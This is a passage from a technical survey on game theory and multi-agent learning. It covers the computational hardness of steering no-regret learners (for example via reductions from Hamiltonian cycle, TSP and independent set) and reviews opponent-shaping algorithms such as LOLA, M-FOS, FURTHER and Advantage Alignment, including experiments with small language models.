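Against more powerful opponents, there may be no computable best response. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a strategy that a Turing machine can carry out but no Turing machine can best-respond to. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that such strategies exist in a large class of games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma. An opponent of this kind can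 run other programs during the game and base its later moves on the results. The best response may then depend on whether those programs ever stop, which no general method can determine.

### Why multiplicative weights has too many states

Multiplicative weights is much simpler than an arbitrary program, and anyone who knows its scores can compute its next move quickly. Planning many moves ahead is harder. Let $h$ be the list of the learner's scores, $y_b(h)$ the probability that it plays $b$, and $B_a$ the list of payoffs that its actions would earn against the optimizer's action $a$. With $\tau$ rounds left, the most the optimizer can still earn with single actions is

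$$V_\tau(h)=\max_a\left[\sum_b y_b(h)\,A(a,b)+V_{\tau-1}(h+B_a)\right],\qquad V_0(h)=0,$$

where $A(a,b)$ is the optimizer's payoff. Backward induction solves this equation if the possible values of $h$ fit in a list. But the learner keeps one score per action, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions. If each of ten scores can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations.

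Not all of these can occur, because the scores depend only on how often the optimizer has used each action. After 1,000 rounds, an optimizer with two actions can have produced at most 1,001 sets of scores. With three actions the limit is 501,501, and with ten it is about $2.9\times10^{21}$. Backward induction is therefore practical if the optimizer has very few actions. In the lag game, where the optimizer has two, a plan for 1,000 rounds involves about 500,000 combinations of scores and time.

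### Fictitious play and a loss of one

To prove that steering is hard, researchers build a game in which good steering would solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, did this for fictitious play, starting from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a directed graph has a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start.

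For a graph with $n$ vertices, the game lasts $n+1$ rounds. The optimizer's actions are the edges of the graph, and the learner has two actions for each vertex, a location and an alarm. The payoffs work as follows:

1. The learner begins at the location of vertex 1. The optimizer earns 1 if it plays an edge that leaves the learner's current location, and 0 otherwise.
2. Playing an edge from $u$ to $v$ adds 1 to the score of location $v$ and usually subtracts 4 from that of location $u$. The learner therefore moves along the edge to $v$.
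3. The same edge adds 0.85 to the alarm for $u$. If the route returns to a vertex too early, an alarm soon has the highest score. The learner then plays the alarm, and the optimizer earns nothing in that round.
4. Leaving vertex 1 costs its location only 0.1, so its score is 0.9 when the route returns there after $n$ edges. This is just enough to beat the alarms, and the optimizer can collect its last point.

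The optimizer can earn 1 in all $n+1$ rounds exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, and otherwise earns at most $n$ in total. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the best possible reward in time polynomial in the numbers of actions, the number of rounds and $1/\epsilon$.

This result does not rule out algorithms that are good enough in practice. On a graph with 9,999 vertices, the two cases differ by one point over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0001 per round. A loss that stays constant as the game gets longer does not affect the long-run average, but a loss of $cT$ over $T$ rounds lowers the average by $c$ however long the game lasts. Ruling out algorithms with a smaller loss than $cT$ would require games in which one wrong plan loses a fixed share of the total.

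The 2024 result has two other limits. Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule, and the learner in the construction has about twice as many actions as there are rounds, so it has little time to learn.

### Multiplicative weights and the travelling salesman

A 2025 paper by Assos and colleagues removed all three limits. Its learner uses multiplicative weights with step size $\eta=T^{-(1-\alpha)}$, and each player has at most $T^\beta$ actions, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be any positive constants up to 1. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $T$ can always find a sequence of single actions whose total reward is within $cT$ of the best sequence's, up to terms that grow more slowly than $T$, where $c$ is a positive constant. The theorem covers games with far fewer actions than rounds, and learners with step sizes as small as $T^{-0.99}$.

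The proof uses a version of the travelling-salesman problem in which every link between two cities has weight 1 or 2, and the aim is to find the tour with the greatest total weight. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour with more than 1067/1068 of that weight.

The optimizer's actions are the links, each in both directions. With $n$ cities, its best plan is roughly to follow a heavy tour and play each link for $k=T/n$ rounds in a row. By the end of each block, the learner puts nearly all its probability on the same link. The optimizer then moves to the next link of the tour. It earns the weight of the previous link in each round until the learner switches to the new one, and then earns the weight of the new link. Each city also has two alarms, one for links into it and one for links out of it. If the optimizer plays either kind of link for much more than $k$ rounds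 in total, the learner switches to the corresponding alarm and the optimizer earns almost nothing for the rest of the game.

The total reward is therefore about $k$ times the weight of a tour. Any tour weighs at least $n$, so the best total is at least about $kn=T$. Losing a fixed fraction of it therefore means losing an amount proportional to $T$.

The first version of the proof, in which the learner starts with specially chosen scores, rules out an algorithm that always gets 1069/1070 of the best reward, but not one that always gets 99%. The full version lets all scores start at zero by adding an action that earns nothing and that the optimizer must play for most of the game before it can collect any reward.

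### Mean-based learners and mixed strategies

Steering remains hard to compute even when the optimizer may randomise. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within $cT$ of the payoff from the best sequence of single actions, even if the optimizer may use a different mixed strategy in every round. Randomising could earn more than this target, since it gives the optimizer more ways to influence the learner. In contrast, randomising makes one-shot commitment easy to compute, because linear programming can search over probabilities.

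The theorem also covers many more learners. A learner is $\gamma_T$-mean-based if it gives probability at most $\gamma_T$ to any action whose score is more than $\gamma_T T$ behind another's. For example, if multiplicative weights has a step size of 0.001 in a game of a million rounds, an action that is 10,000 points behind the leader is about 22,000 times less likely to be played. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 points is only 1% of the maximum possible total. The theorem applies to every deterministic mean-based learner that reacts fast enough. A learner is deterministic if past play fixes its probabilities, and it reacts fast enough if $\gamma_T T$ grows more slowly than $T^{1-\zeta}$, where the constant $\zeta>0$ also limits the size of the games.

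The problem is still hard even if the algorithm is designed for one particular learning rule. Fictitious play also meets the condition, since it never plays an action that is behind. The theorem therefore settles whether an efficient algorithm could steer fictitious play with a loss that grows more slowly than $T$, which the 2024 paper left open.

### The 2026 construction on a three-vertex graph

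Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis start from the independent set problem. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and finding a large one is NP-hard. In the path 1–2–3, which has edges 12 and 23, the largest independent set is {1, 3}.

The optimizer has seven actions: Setup, and an Activate and a Harvest action for each vertex. The learner has nine: Neutral, a Pay action for each vertex, an alarm for each vertex and an alarm for each edge. The optimizer earns 1 when it harvests a vertex while the learner plays Pay for the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. Neutral always has a score of 0. The table shows how the optimizer's actions change the scores of the learner's other actions.

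| Optimizer's action | Pay $v$ | Alarm for vertex $v$ | Alarm for an edge at $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Activate $v$ | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Harvest $v$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In a graph with $N$ vertices, the numbers in the Setup row are $-1/N$ and $-3/(2N)$. Setup changes the scores for all vertices and edges at once.

Suppose the game lasts 900 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest score. The optimizer can proceed like this:

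| Rounds | Optimizer's action | Pay 1 | Pay 2 | Pay 3 | Highest alarm | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | Setup | −100 | −100 | −100 | −150 | 0 |
| 301–450 | Activate 1 | 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 451–500 | Harvest 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–650 | Activate 3 | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 651–700 | Harvest 3 | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The scores are those at the end of each block. Setup lowers the score of every Pay action below that of Neutral, so the optimizer has to use some rounds to activate a vertex before earning anything from it. Activation then puts Pay 1 ahead by 50 points. Each round of harvesting earns the optimizer 1 and reduces the lead by 1, so it earns 50 in total from vertex 1. Vertex 3 works the same way, and the optimizer can play Setup for the last 200 rounds.

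The alarm for vertex 1 prevents the optimizer from harvesting that vertex again immediately. After the first harvest, Pay 1 and this alarm both have a score of 0. Activating vertex 1 again would raise both scores equally, so Pay 1's score could not exceed the alarm's.

The edge alarms prevent the optimizer from earning a payoff at two neighbouring vertices. If the optimizer activates vertex 2 after harvesting vertex 1, the score of Pay 2 rises to 50, but both activations have raised the score of the alarm for edge 12, which stands at 150. The learner therefore plays the alarm, and harvesting vertex 2 earns nothing. More activation raises both scores equally. More Setup lowers the alarm's score faster than Pay 2's, but only by 1/6 per round, so closing the gap of 100 would take 600 rounds, and only 250 remain.

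The optimizer can use the same schedule on a graph with $N$ vertices to harvest every vertex of an independent set of size $q$ and earn about $qT/(6N)$. For the path, this is 2 × 900/18 = 100. A learner that uses multiplicative weights plays a Pay action less reliably when that action's lead is small, so the optimizer loses some reward at the end of each harvest. The proof uses blocks long enough to make this loss negligible.

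### Why no other plan does much better

The optimizer could depart from this schedule by mixing all its actions in every round, or by adding more Setup to make previously unusable vertices available. The proof has to show that every profitable plan still contains a large independent set.

Let $L$ be the number of Setup rounds so far divided by $N$, counting fractions of rounds if the optimizer randomises. Pay $v$ is ahead of Neutral only if the optimizer has activated $v$ at least $L$ times, and ahead of the edge alarms only if the optimizer has activated each neighbour of $v$ at most $L/2$ times. The proof relaxes these limits to $0.9L$ and $0.6L$ because the learner may also play actions that are slightly behind.

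Two neighbours cannot both meet these conditions at the same moment, but they could at different times, because $L$ grows and an old activation count can become small in comparison. The proof therefore divides the game into periods in which $L$ grows by less than a factor of 1.5. For example, if $L$ goes from 100 to 150 in one period, a vertex $v$ that qualifies has an activation count of at least 90, which can never fall. A neighbour could qualify later in that period only if the count for $v$ were below 0.6 × 150 = 90. The vertices that qualify in one period therefore form an independent set, whatever mixture of actions the optimizer uses.

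The vertex alarms limit the reward from each of these vertices within a period. The total reward over all periods is therefore at most about $6qT/N$, where $q$ is the size of the largest independent set found in this way. An algorithm can read these sets from the optimizer's action counts without simulating the learner.

This upper bound is 36 times the reward of the simple schedule, so the proof needs two kinds of graph that are hard to tell apart but whose largest independent sets differ in size by a factor of more than 36. Irit Dinur and Samuel Safra proved that, for a certain constant $r$, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have an independent set of size $N/r$ from graphs in which no independent set is larger than $N/(128r)$. The optimizer can earn about $T/(6r)$ in the first case and at most about $T/(21r)$ in the second. An efficient algorithm that always came within $T/(24r)$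 of the best reward would earn at least about $T/(8r)$ in the first case. This is more than is possible in the second case, so its reward would reveal which kind of graph it was given.

The proof requires games of more than $6N^4$ rounds, which is over 600 million for a graph with 100 vertices. The constant $c=1/(24r)$ is small because $r$ is large. The theorem shows that no efficient method works for all games, but it gives little idea of how much reward an optimizer would lose in a game of ordinary size.

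### Where efficient steering is possible

A near-optimal steering strategy is easy to compute in a zero-sum game. In each round, the optimizer can compute the learner's current probabilities and choose the action that earns the most against them, without planning ahead. This myopic rule earns at least the value of the game in every round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that the learner's regret limits how much more any plan can earn, so the myopic rule is within that regret of the best plan.

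Against the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, the 2024 paper by Assos and colleagues finds the exact optimum. Let $Z_t=\sum_b e^{\eta h_b(t)}$ be the sum of the learner's weights at time $t$. In a zero-sum game, whatever the optimizer gains lowers the learner's scores, and its total reward works out to

$$\frac{\ln Z_0-\ln Z_T}{\eta}.$$

The optimizer's total payoff depends only on the final scores, and so only on how much time it spends on each action, not on the order. Playing one mixed strategy throughout is therefore optimal, and convex optimisation can find that strategy efficiently. Against ordinary multiplicative weights, the same strategy earns at least as much, and it falls short of the best plan by at most $\eta T/2$ if payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The order does matter in the lag game, which is not zero-sum, and the optimizer would lose heavily if it played Bottom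 before Top.

In other games, several kinds of structure make steering tractable:

- **The learner has two actions or no swap regret.** The adjusted Stackelberg strategy from the previous section is then nearly optimal, under the same assumption about the learner's actions, and linear programming can compute it.
- **Both players have two actions.** Backward induction over action counts then takes polynomial time. For zero-sum games of this size, Xinxiang Guo and Yifen Mu worked out the optimal strategy against multiplicative weights in 2023.
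- **The learner has a short memory.** If both players have two actions and the learner remembers the last three rounds, it has 64 possible memories. With ten rounds it has about a million. Alireza Masoumian and James Wright developed a method for cases in which the optimizer does not know how much the opponent remembers.
- **The game is an auction or a contract.** Researchers have found efficient, nearly optimal strategies for sellers facing learning buyers and for employers who offer contracts to learning workers. These rely on the structure of the payoffs, as the giveaway auction described earlier does.

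The 2025 paper leaves open whether the running time could be exponential only in the smaller of the two players' action sets and polynomial in everything else, which would make games with one small action set easy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's theorem does not cover projected gradient descent, which adjusts the learner's probabilities directly, and they ask whether efficient planning is possible against it.

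### What this means for active equilibrium

Checking an active equilibrium means solving a steering problem for every agent. For two agents with only a few parameter settings each, this takes two linear programs. The number of combinations of settings grows exponentially with the number of agents, as in Gilboa's result.

The independent-set games show that checking whether a pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium can be hard with only two agents, if one uses multiplicative weights and the other may choose any plan. Suppose the optimizer plays Setup in every round of a finite game. The learner soon settles on Neutral and could gain almost nothing by changing its rule. The optimizer earns 0, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium if no other plan would earn the optimizer much more. Whether another plan could earn $T/(8r)$ depends on whether the graph has a large independent set,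 which is NP-hard to determine.

This argument concerns games with a known number of rounds, while active equilibrium uses the long-run average reward. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that their result does not automatically carry over to that setting, because their learner's step size may depend on the length of the game, and a profit that the optimizer can make only once does not affect the long-run average. They leave open how hard it is to approximate the best long-run average against one fixed learning rule, and whether short repeating sequences of actions would achieve it.

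The result is also a worst-case result. The construction's payoffs are tuned so that alarms and Pay actions balance exactly, and its action sets grow with the length of the game. Small random changes to the payoffs might make the problem easier. Changing each payoff by up to $\tau$ can shift a score by up to $\tau T$ over the game, and nobody has established how large $\tau$ can be before the proof fails or efficient algorithms become possible.

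An equilibrium can be easy to find even when the checking problem is hard. In each of the independent-set games, it is an active equilibrium for the optimizer always to play Setup and the learner always to play Neutral, with neither ever updating. The learner would lose by choosing anything else against Setup, and the optimizer earns 0 against Neutral whatever it does. Both facts can be verified from the payoff table without knowing anything about the graph's independent sets.

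## Learning algorithms that steer other learners

An optimizer that knows a learner's update rule can in principle plan how to steer it, but in reinforcement learning an agent usually has to learn from experience how to steer. Algorithms for this differ in how many of the other agent's updates they account for and in what information about that agent they require. Most search for a good response to one kind of learner, which is less than an active equilibrium requires.

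### LOLA: one update ahead

Jakob Foerster and colleagues started this line of work in 2018 with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the players' expected payoffs. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff as if the other player's parameters were fixed. A LOLA player expects the other to take one such naive step, $\Delta_2=\eta\,\nabla_2V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, and maximises its payoff after that step. By the chain rule, the gradient of $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta_2)$ is

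$$\nabla_1V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta_2)+\left(\frac{\partial\Delta_2}{\partial\theta_1}\right)^{\top}\nabla_2V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta_2).$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient against the updated opponent. The second, the steering term, multiplies the effect of player 1's parameters on the opponent's step by the effect of that step on player 1's payoff. The original algorithm uses a first-order approximation of this expression.

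In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the row player chooses Bach with probability 0.7 and the column player with probability 0.2. The row player's naive slope is −0.4, towards Stravinsky. If both players use steps of 0.05, the first LOLA term is −0.385 and the steering term is 0.165, for a total of −0.22. The row player still moves towards Stravinsky, but more slowly than under naive learning, and play ends there. With steps of 0.2, the total is +0.32 and play ends at Bach. As shown earlier, a row player who always chooses Bach can bring a learner with steps of 0.05 to Bach in 16 updates. LOLA does not find this strategy because it accounts for only the first of those updates.

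LOLA also needs policies that react to past play. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff in the current round by 1, whatever the other player does. So if policies ignore history, player 1's parameters have no effect on the opponent's step, and the steering term is zero. LOLA experiments therefore use policies with five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A player who cooperates more often after the opponent has cooperated then gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

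With such policies, two LOLA players can cooperate. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment and found that two LOLA players averaged −1.04 per round, compared with −1.98 for two naive learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three drawbacks of LOLA: it assumes a known learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives and accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's update.

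### When both players use LOLA

A LOLA player assumes that its opponent will take a naive step, so its prediction is wrong if the opponent also uses LOLA. In the example with steps of 0.05, the row player expects the column player's probability of Bach to rise by 0.005. But a column player who uses LOLA lowers it by 0.0085 to try to steer the row player towards Stravinsky.

Timon Willi and colleagues proposed a repair in 2022, Consistent LOLA (COLA). It looks for two update functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ that correctly predict each other:

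$$h_1=\alpha\nabla_1\big[V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+h_2)\big],\qquad h_2=\alpha\nabla_2\big[V_2(\theta_1+h_1,\theta_2)\big].$$

Both updates depend on both players' parameters, and the gradients take this into account. COLA represents the updates with a neural network and trains it to satisfy the equations. In Bach or Stravinsky, a solution can be worked out by hand:

| Both players use | Change in row's probability of Bach | Change in column's |
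|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −0.0200 | +0.0050 |
| LOLA | −0.0110 | −0.0085 |
| Consistent updates | −0.0125 | −0.0079 |

Consistency is weaker than equilibrium. Even when each player correctly predicts the other's next update, one of them might still earn more in the long run with a different rule. For example, a row player who held out for Bach would earn more if the column player eventually gave way. Over one update, LOLA approximates a best response to a naive learner, and COLA makes two steering agents' predictions agree.

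Later methods still differentiate through the opponent's response but change what they differentiate. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (May 2026) works on the opponent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters, and it too computes a response to a modelled opponent. The paper reports better behaviour in simple mixed-motive games, but in games with hidden roles the results depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated values.

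### M-FOS: whole episodes as moves

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Christopher Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks many updates ahead. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, it does this without an explicit model of the opponent. Instead, the steering agent plays a meta-game in which every move lasts a whole episode of the original game:

1. The state of the meta-game consists of all players' current policy parameters.
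2. The steering agent's move is to choose the policy it will use for the next episode.
3. Its reward is what that policy earns during the episode.
4. The other players then update their policies, which produces the next state.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise total reward over many episodes, so a low-reward episode is worthwhile if it changes the opponent's later behaviour in a way that raises the total. The meta-game is the steering problem from the previous section with one decision per episode, and M-FOS searches for an approximate solution by trial and error.

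Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent usually learns extortion. Suppose it cooperates with probability 0.8 after the opponent cooperates and always defects after the opponent defects. Cooperating lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 now but raises its expected payoff in the next round by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the opponent's best response is to always cooperate. The agent then averages −0.8 and the opponent −1.4. Lowering the probability from 0.8 to just above 0.5 raises the agent's average to about −0.5 and lowers the opponent's to just above the −2 it could get by always defecting.

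In a replication by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS averaged about −0.48 and the naive learner about −2.17. Always defecting guarantees at least −2, so the naive learner would have done better by switching to that strategy, which means the pair was not in equilibrium. M-FOS found a good response to a learner that other players could also easily exploit.

M-FOS uses one component to play the game and another to choose the first one's policy, which makes it hard to scale. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues combined these components in SHAPER, a recurrent neural network whose memory persists between episodes. It can observe how the opponent changes without access to the opponent's parameters. Like M-FOS, it optimises over a finite number of updates.

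### FURTHER: learning with an infinite horizon

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defined active equilibrium and introduced FURTHER (Fully Reinforcing Active Influence with Average Reward), an algorithm that maximises long-run average reward instead of a total over finitely many updates. Ideally, an agent would also optimise its own update rule, but the paper treats this as too hard to compute, so FURTHER looks for one fixed policy that does well against agents that keep learning.

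The policy can still react to how the others change. Because the agent cannot see their parameters $\theta_{-i}$, it infers a short list of numbers $\hat z_t$, called a latent strategy, to stand in for them. An encoder network updates this list from the agent's latest experience, and a decoder network uses it to predict the others' actions. The two networks learn together by maximising the expected value of

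$$\sum_t\Big[\log p(a_{-i,t}\mid s_t,\hat z_t)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat z_t\mid\tau_{t-1})\,\|\,p(\hat z_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is larger when the predictions are accurate. The second measures how much the distribution over latent strategies changes from one step to the next, so it discourages abrupt jumps. In practice, its weight is only 0.01. The matrix-game experiments use five latent numbers, which need not match the opponent's actual Q-values as long as they help predict its behaviour.

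The agent also learns the differential value of each situation, the sum of the gaps between future rewards and the long-run average $\rho_i$. This value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next:

$$v_i(s,\theta_{-i})=\mathbb E\big[R_i(s,a)-\rho_i+v_i(s',\theta'_{-i})\big].$$

The equation accounts for influence because the next value depends on the others' updated parameters $\theta'_{-i}$. In one example, the column player switches to Bach after seeing the row player choose it three times in a row. If the row player always chooses Bach, $\rho_i$ is 2. The table gives the value of each choice, assuming the row player returns to Bach afterwards.

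| Column player's counter | Choose Bach | Choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −7 |
| 1 | −4 | −7 |
| 2 | −2 | −7 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 |

When the counter is at 2, playing Stravinsky earns 1 immediately and playing Bach earns nothing. But playing Stravinsky resets the counter, so its total payoff is 5 lower than Bach's.

The policy gradient then raises the probability of actions with high values. Let $q_i(s,\theta_{-i},a)$ be the value of joint action $a$, computed as in the table, and $\mu$ the long-run distribution of states and parameters. If play settles to a fixed distribution,

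$$\nabla\rho_i=\sum_{s,\theta_{-i}}\mu(s,\theta_{-i})\sum_{a_i}\nabla\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s;\theta_{-i})\,q_i(s,\theta_{-i},a).$$

Unlike LOLA, this method does not require differentiating the opponent's update rule. The agent estimates the effects of influence from experience through $q_i$.

A correct gradient does not guarantee that the agent will find the best way to steer. Suppose the row player chooses Bach with probability $x$ in every round, whatever the counter shows. The average reward is

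$$\rho(x)=1-x-x^3+3x^4.$$

This is 2 at $x=1$, but it falls as $x$ rises from 0, so for an agent that usually gives in, each small increase in persistence lowers its reward. Gradient ascent reaches Bach only if $x$ starts above about 0.54, or about 0.79 if the column player needs 14 rounds of persistence instead of three. FURTHER builds on soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, and the randomness helps it discover long runs of Bach.

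### FURTHER's experiments

The paper compares FURTHER with two main baselines, LILI and MASAC. Like FURTHER, LILI models how the other agents learn, but it maximises discounted reward. MASAC has access to the other agents' current policies during training but treats those policies as fixed. Each experiment used 20 random seeds.

| Setting | Result for FURTHER |
|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky against a Q-learner | Consistently reached Bach, while LILI often settled at Stravinsky and MASAC did worse than LILI |
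| Coordination game, both players using the same algorithm | Consistently reached the better of two equilibria, while the baselines sometimes reached the worse one |
| Matching pennies against each baseline | Accumulated more reward than LILI and MASAC |
| RoboSumo, in which two simulated four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring | Won 60.6% of bouts against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC |
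| Battle between two teams of 25 agents on a grid | Did better than a team using LILI |

In the first experiment, the Q-learner used the learning rate and discount factor given earlier, explored 5% of the time and started with Q-values that favoured Stravinsky. In the battle, every agent learned separately and predicted only the average action of its neighbours, so it didn't have to model 49 others individually.

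The first result supports looking far ahead, but it does not show that the average-reward objective caused the difference. LILI's discount factor was 0.99 in the listed settings, which by the earlier calculation is high enough to make holding out for Bach worthwhile, at least if the Q-learner starts from the estimates assumed there. LILI may instead have failed because long-delayed values are hard to learn. In the paper's experiments, it performed poorly at every discount factor tested, and its value estimates became unstable as the factor approached 1. Average reward may therefore have helped mainly by making learning more stable.

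None of the experiments tested for an active equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, the column player would earn 2 instead of 1 if it replaced Q-learning with a rule that always plays Stravinsky and the FURTHER agent eventually switched to Stravinsky too. Only in the coordination game is it clear that neither player could have gained by deviating, because both receive the same payoffs and they reached the highest one. In matching pennies, FURTHER's gains show that the baselines were exploitable, but not how much a better opponent could have won from FURTHER.

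FURTHER approximates a best response to a learner over an infinite horizon, restricted to fixed policies. Its theory treats the agent's own policy as fixed, but in self-play both agents are learning, an inconsistency similar to LOLA's. The experiments set the period to 1, so they do not test how well the method handles the longer cycles that the definition of active equilibrium allows.

### Advantage Alignment

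Advantage Alignment, published in 2025, avoids both LOLA's second derivatives and the long meta-games of M-FOS. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average. The method replaces agent $i$'s advantage with

$$A_i^*(s_t,a_t)=A_i(s_t,a_t)+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_i(s_k,a_k)\right)A_j(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of steering. If recent play has gone well for agent $i$, the formula favours actions that help the others. If it has gone badly, the formula favours actions that hurt them.

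Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma currently choose at random and their advantages count only the current round. Cooperating is then 0.5 worse than average for the player who does it and 1 better than average for the other. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a player's discounted past advantages add up to 0.855 after two rounds of mutual cooperation. The modified advantage of cooperating is $-0.5+0.9\times0.855\approx0.27$, so learning makes cooperation more likely. After two rounds of mutual defection, it is about −1.27, so learning makes cooperation less likely, and the players end up with something like tit-for-tat.

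Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a 100-year economic simulation. By default, it has five companies, which decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors, who decide which companies to fund. The original settings did not create much of a social dilemma, so the researchers made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when the PPO investors received extra rewards for backing greener companies. The Advantage Alignment agents also brought climate risk down to the simulation's minimum, 0.48, with less spending.

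PPO agents trained to maximise everyone's total reward did poorly once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suggest that each agent had difficulty learning how its own actions affected the total.

Part of the cooperation may come from errors in the agents' value estimates. While policies improve, the estimates lag behind, so outcomes tend to look better than expected. This makes past advantages positive on average, so the formula encourages agents to help one another regardless of how the others behaved. Duque and colleagues argue that this early bias keeps the agents from settling into selfish behaviour, and that it fades as the estimates improve.

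In the investment results, everyone used the same algorithm, with one set of parameters shared by all companies and another by all investors. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a single company could profit by switching to selfish learning while the others kept paying to reduce climate risk. Advantage Alignment's formula is a response to other learners, and its use in self-play led to cooperation, but neither fact establishes that using it is an equilibrium.

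Its results in simpler games are also in some doubt. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method for the prisoner's dilemma, none of their six runs reproduced the published policy. Their version may differ from the original, because the original authors released neither the code nor the payoffs for that experiment.

### Steering by language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can steer another as it learns. Both players used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and chose each action by generating a single token. The opponent updated its parameters with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The steering agent updated only after five episodes, using the total reward from all of them. Its prompt contained the last joint action and a count of earlier outcomes, so it could observe signs of the opponent's learning but not the opponent's parameters.

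The experiments also included chicken and the stag hunt. In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and going straight earns more unless both do it. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Steering agent | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
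| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the steering agent when both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

To produce these results, the steering agent had to receive a summary of past play and learn over several of its opponent's updates. Giving an ordinary learner the summary was not enough.

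In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the trained pairs were far from equilibrium. The opponent could have earned at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and an average of 0 in matching pennies by tossing a fair coin. In chicken and the stag hunt, the players reached equilibria of the one-shot game, and the steering agent's influence determined which one. These runs all paired a steering agent with an ordinary learner, so they measured responses to learners. The study did not test two steering agents together or models larger than this one, which has about two billion parameters.

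### From mutual extortion to cooperation

In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues offered an explanation for why two steering agents that learn to extort end up cooperating with each other. Their method, which uses learning-aware policy gradients, trains an agent on long histories that span many of its opponents' updates, so the agent can learn how its actions affect their learning without knowing the update rule. The agent learns to extort naive learners. When two such agents meet, each one's attempts at extortion give the other a reason to cooperate, so both move towards cooperation. The training population needs both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. Without naive learners, which make extortion profitable in the first place, the agents may never leave mutual defection.

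In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar effect without separate naive learners. Their agents adapt in context, changing their behaviour during an episode in response to what has happened so far. Their network weights stay fixed during the episode and change only between rounds of training. Each agent therefore learns quickly within an episode, when others can steer it, and slowly over the course of training, when it can discover how to steer others.

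The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of their episodes were against another learning agent, and half against a randomly chosen fixed policy that looked only at the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. Across ten seeds, agents using either of two learning algorithms came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection if they never met the fixed policies, or if they were told who their opponent was. In both cases, they had less need to work out an opponent's behaviour during play.

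Weis and colleagues then separated the process into stages. An agent trained only against random fixed policies learned to find a good response within an episode. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first one learned to extort it. When two extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, but with one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

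This is evidence about where joint learning leads, not about whether the final agents are in an equilibrium of learning rules. The extortion test used the agent from the first stage, so it leaves open whether a new agent could also learn to extort the agents that came to cooperate in the full mixed population. The paper defines an equilibrium for its model-based agents, but this is a different condition, based on how well they predict one another.

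The earlier result by Meulemans and colleagues has also proved hard to reproduce. As with Advantage Alignment, Lee and colleagues had no released code to work from. Their rebuilt version of the algorithm learned to steer naive learners but did not reproduce the mixed-population results.

### Steering agents against one another

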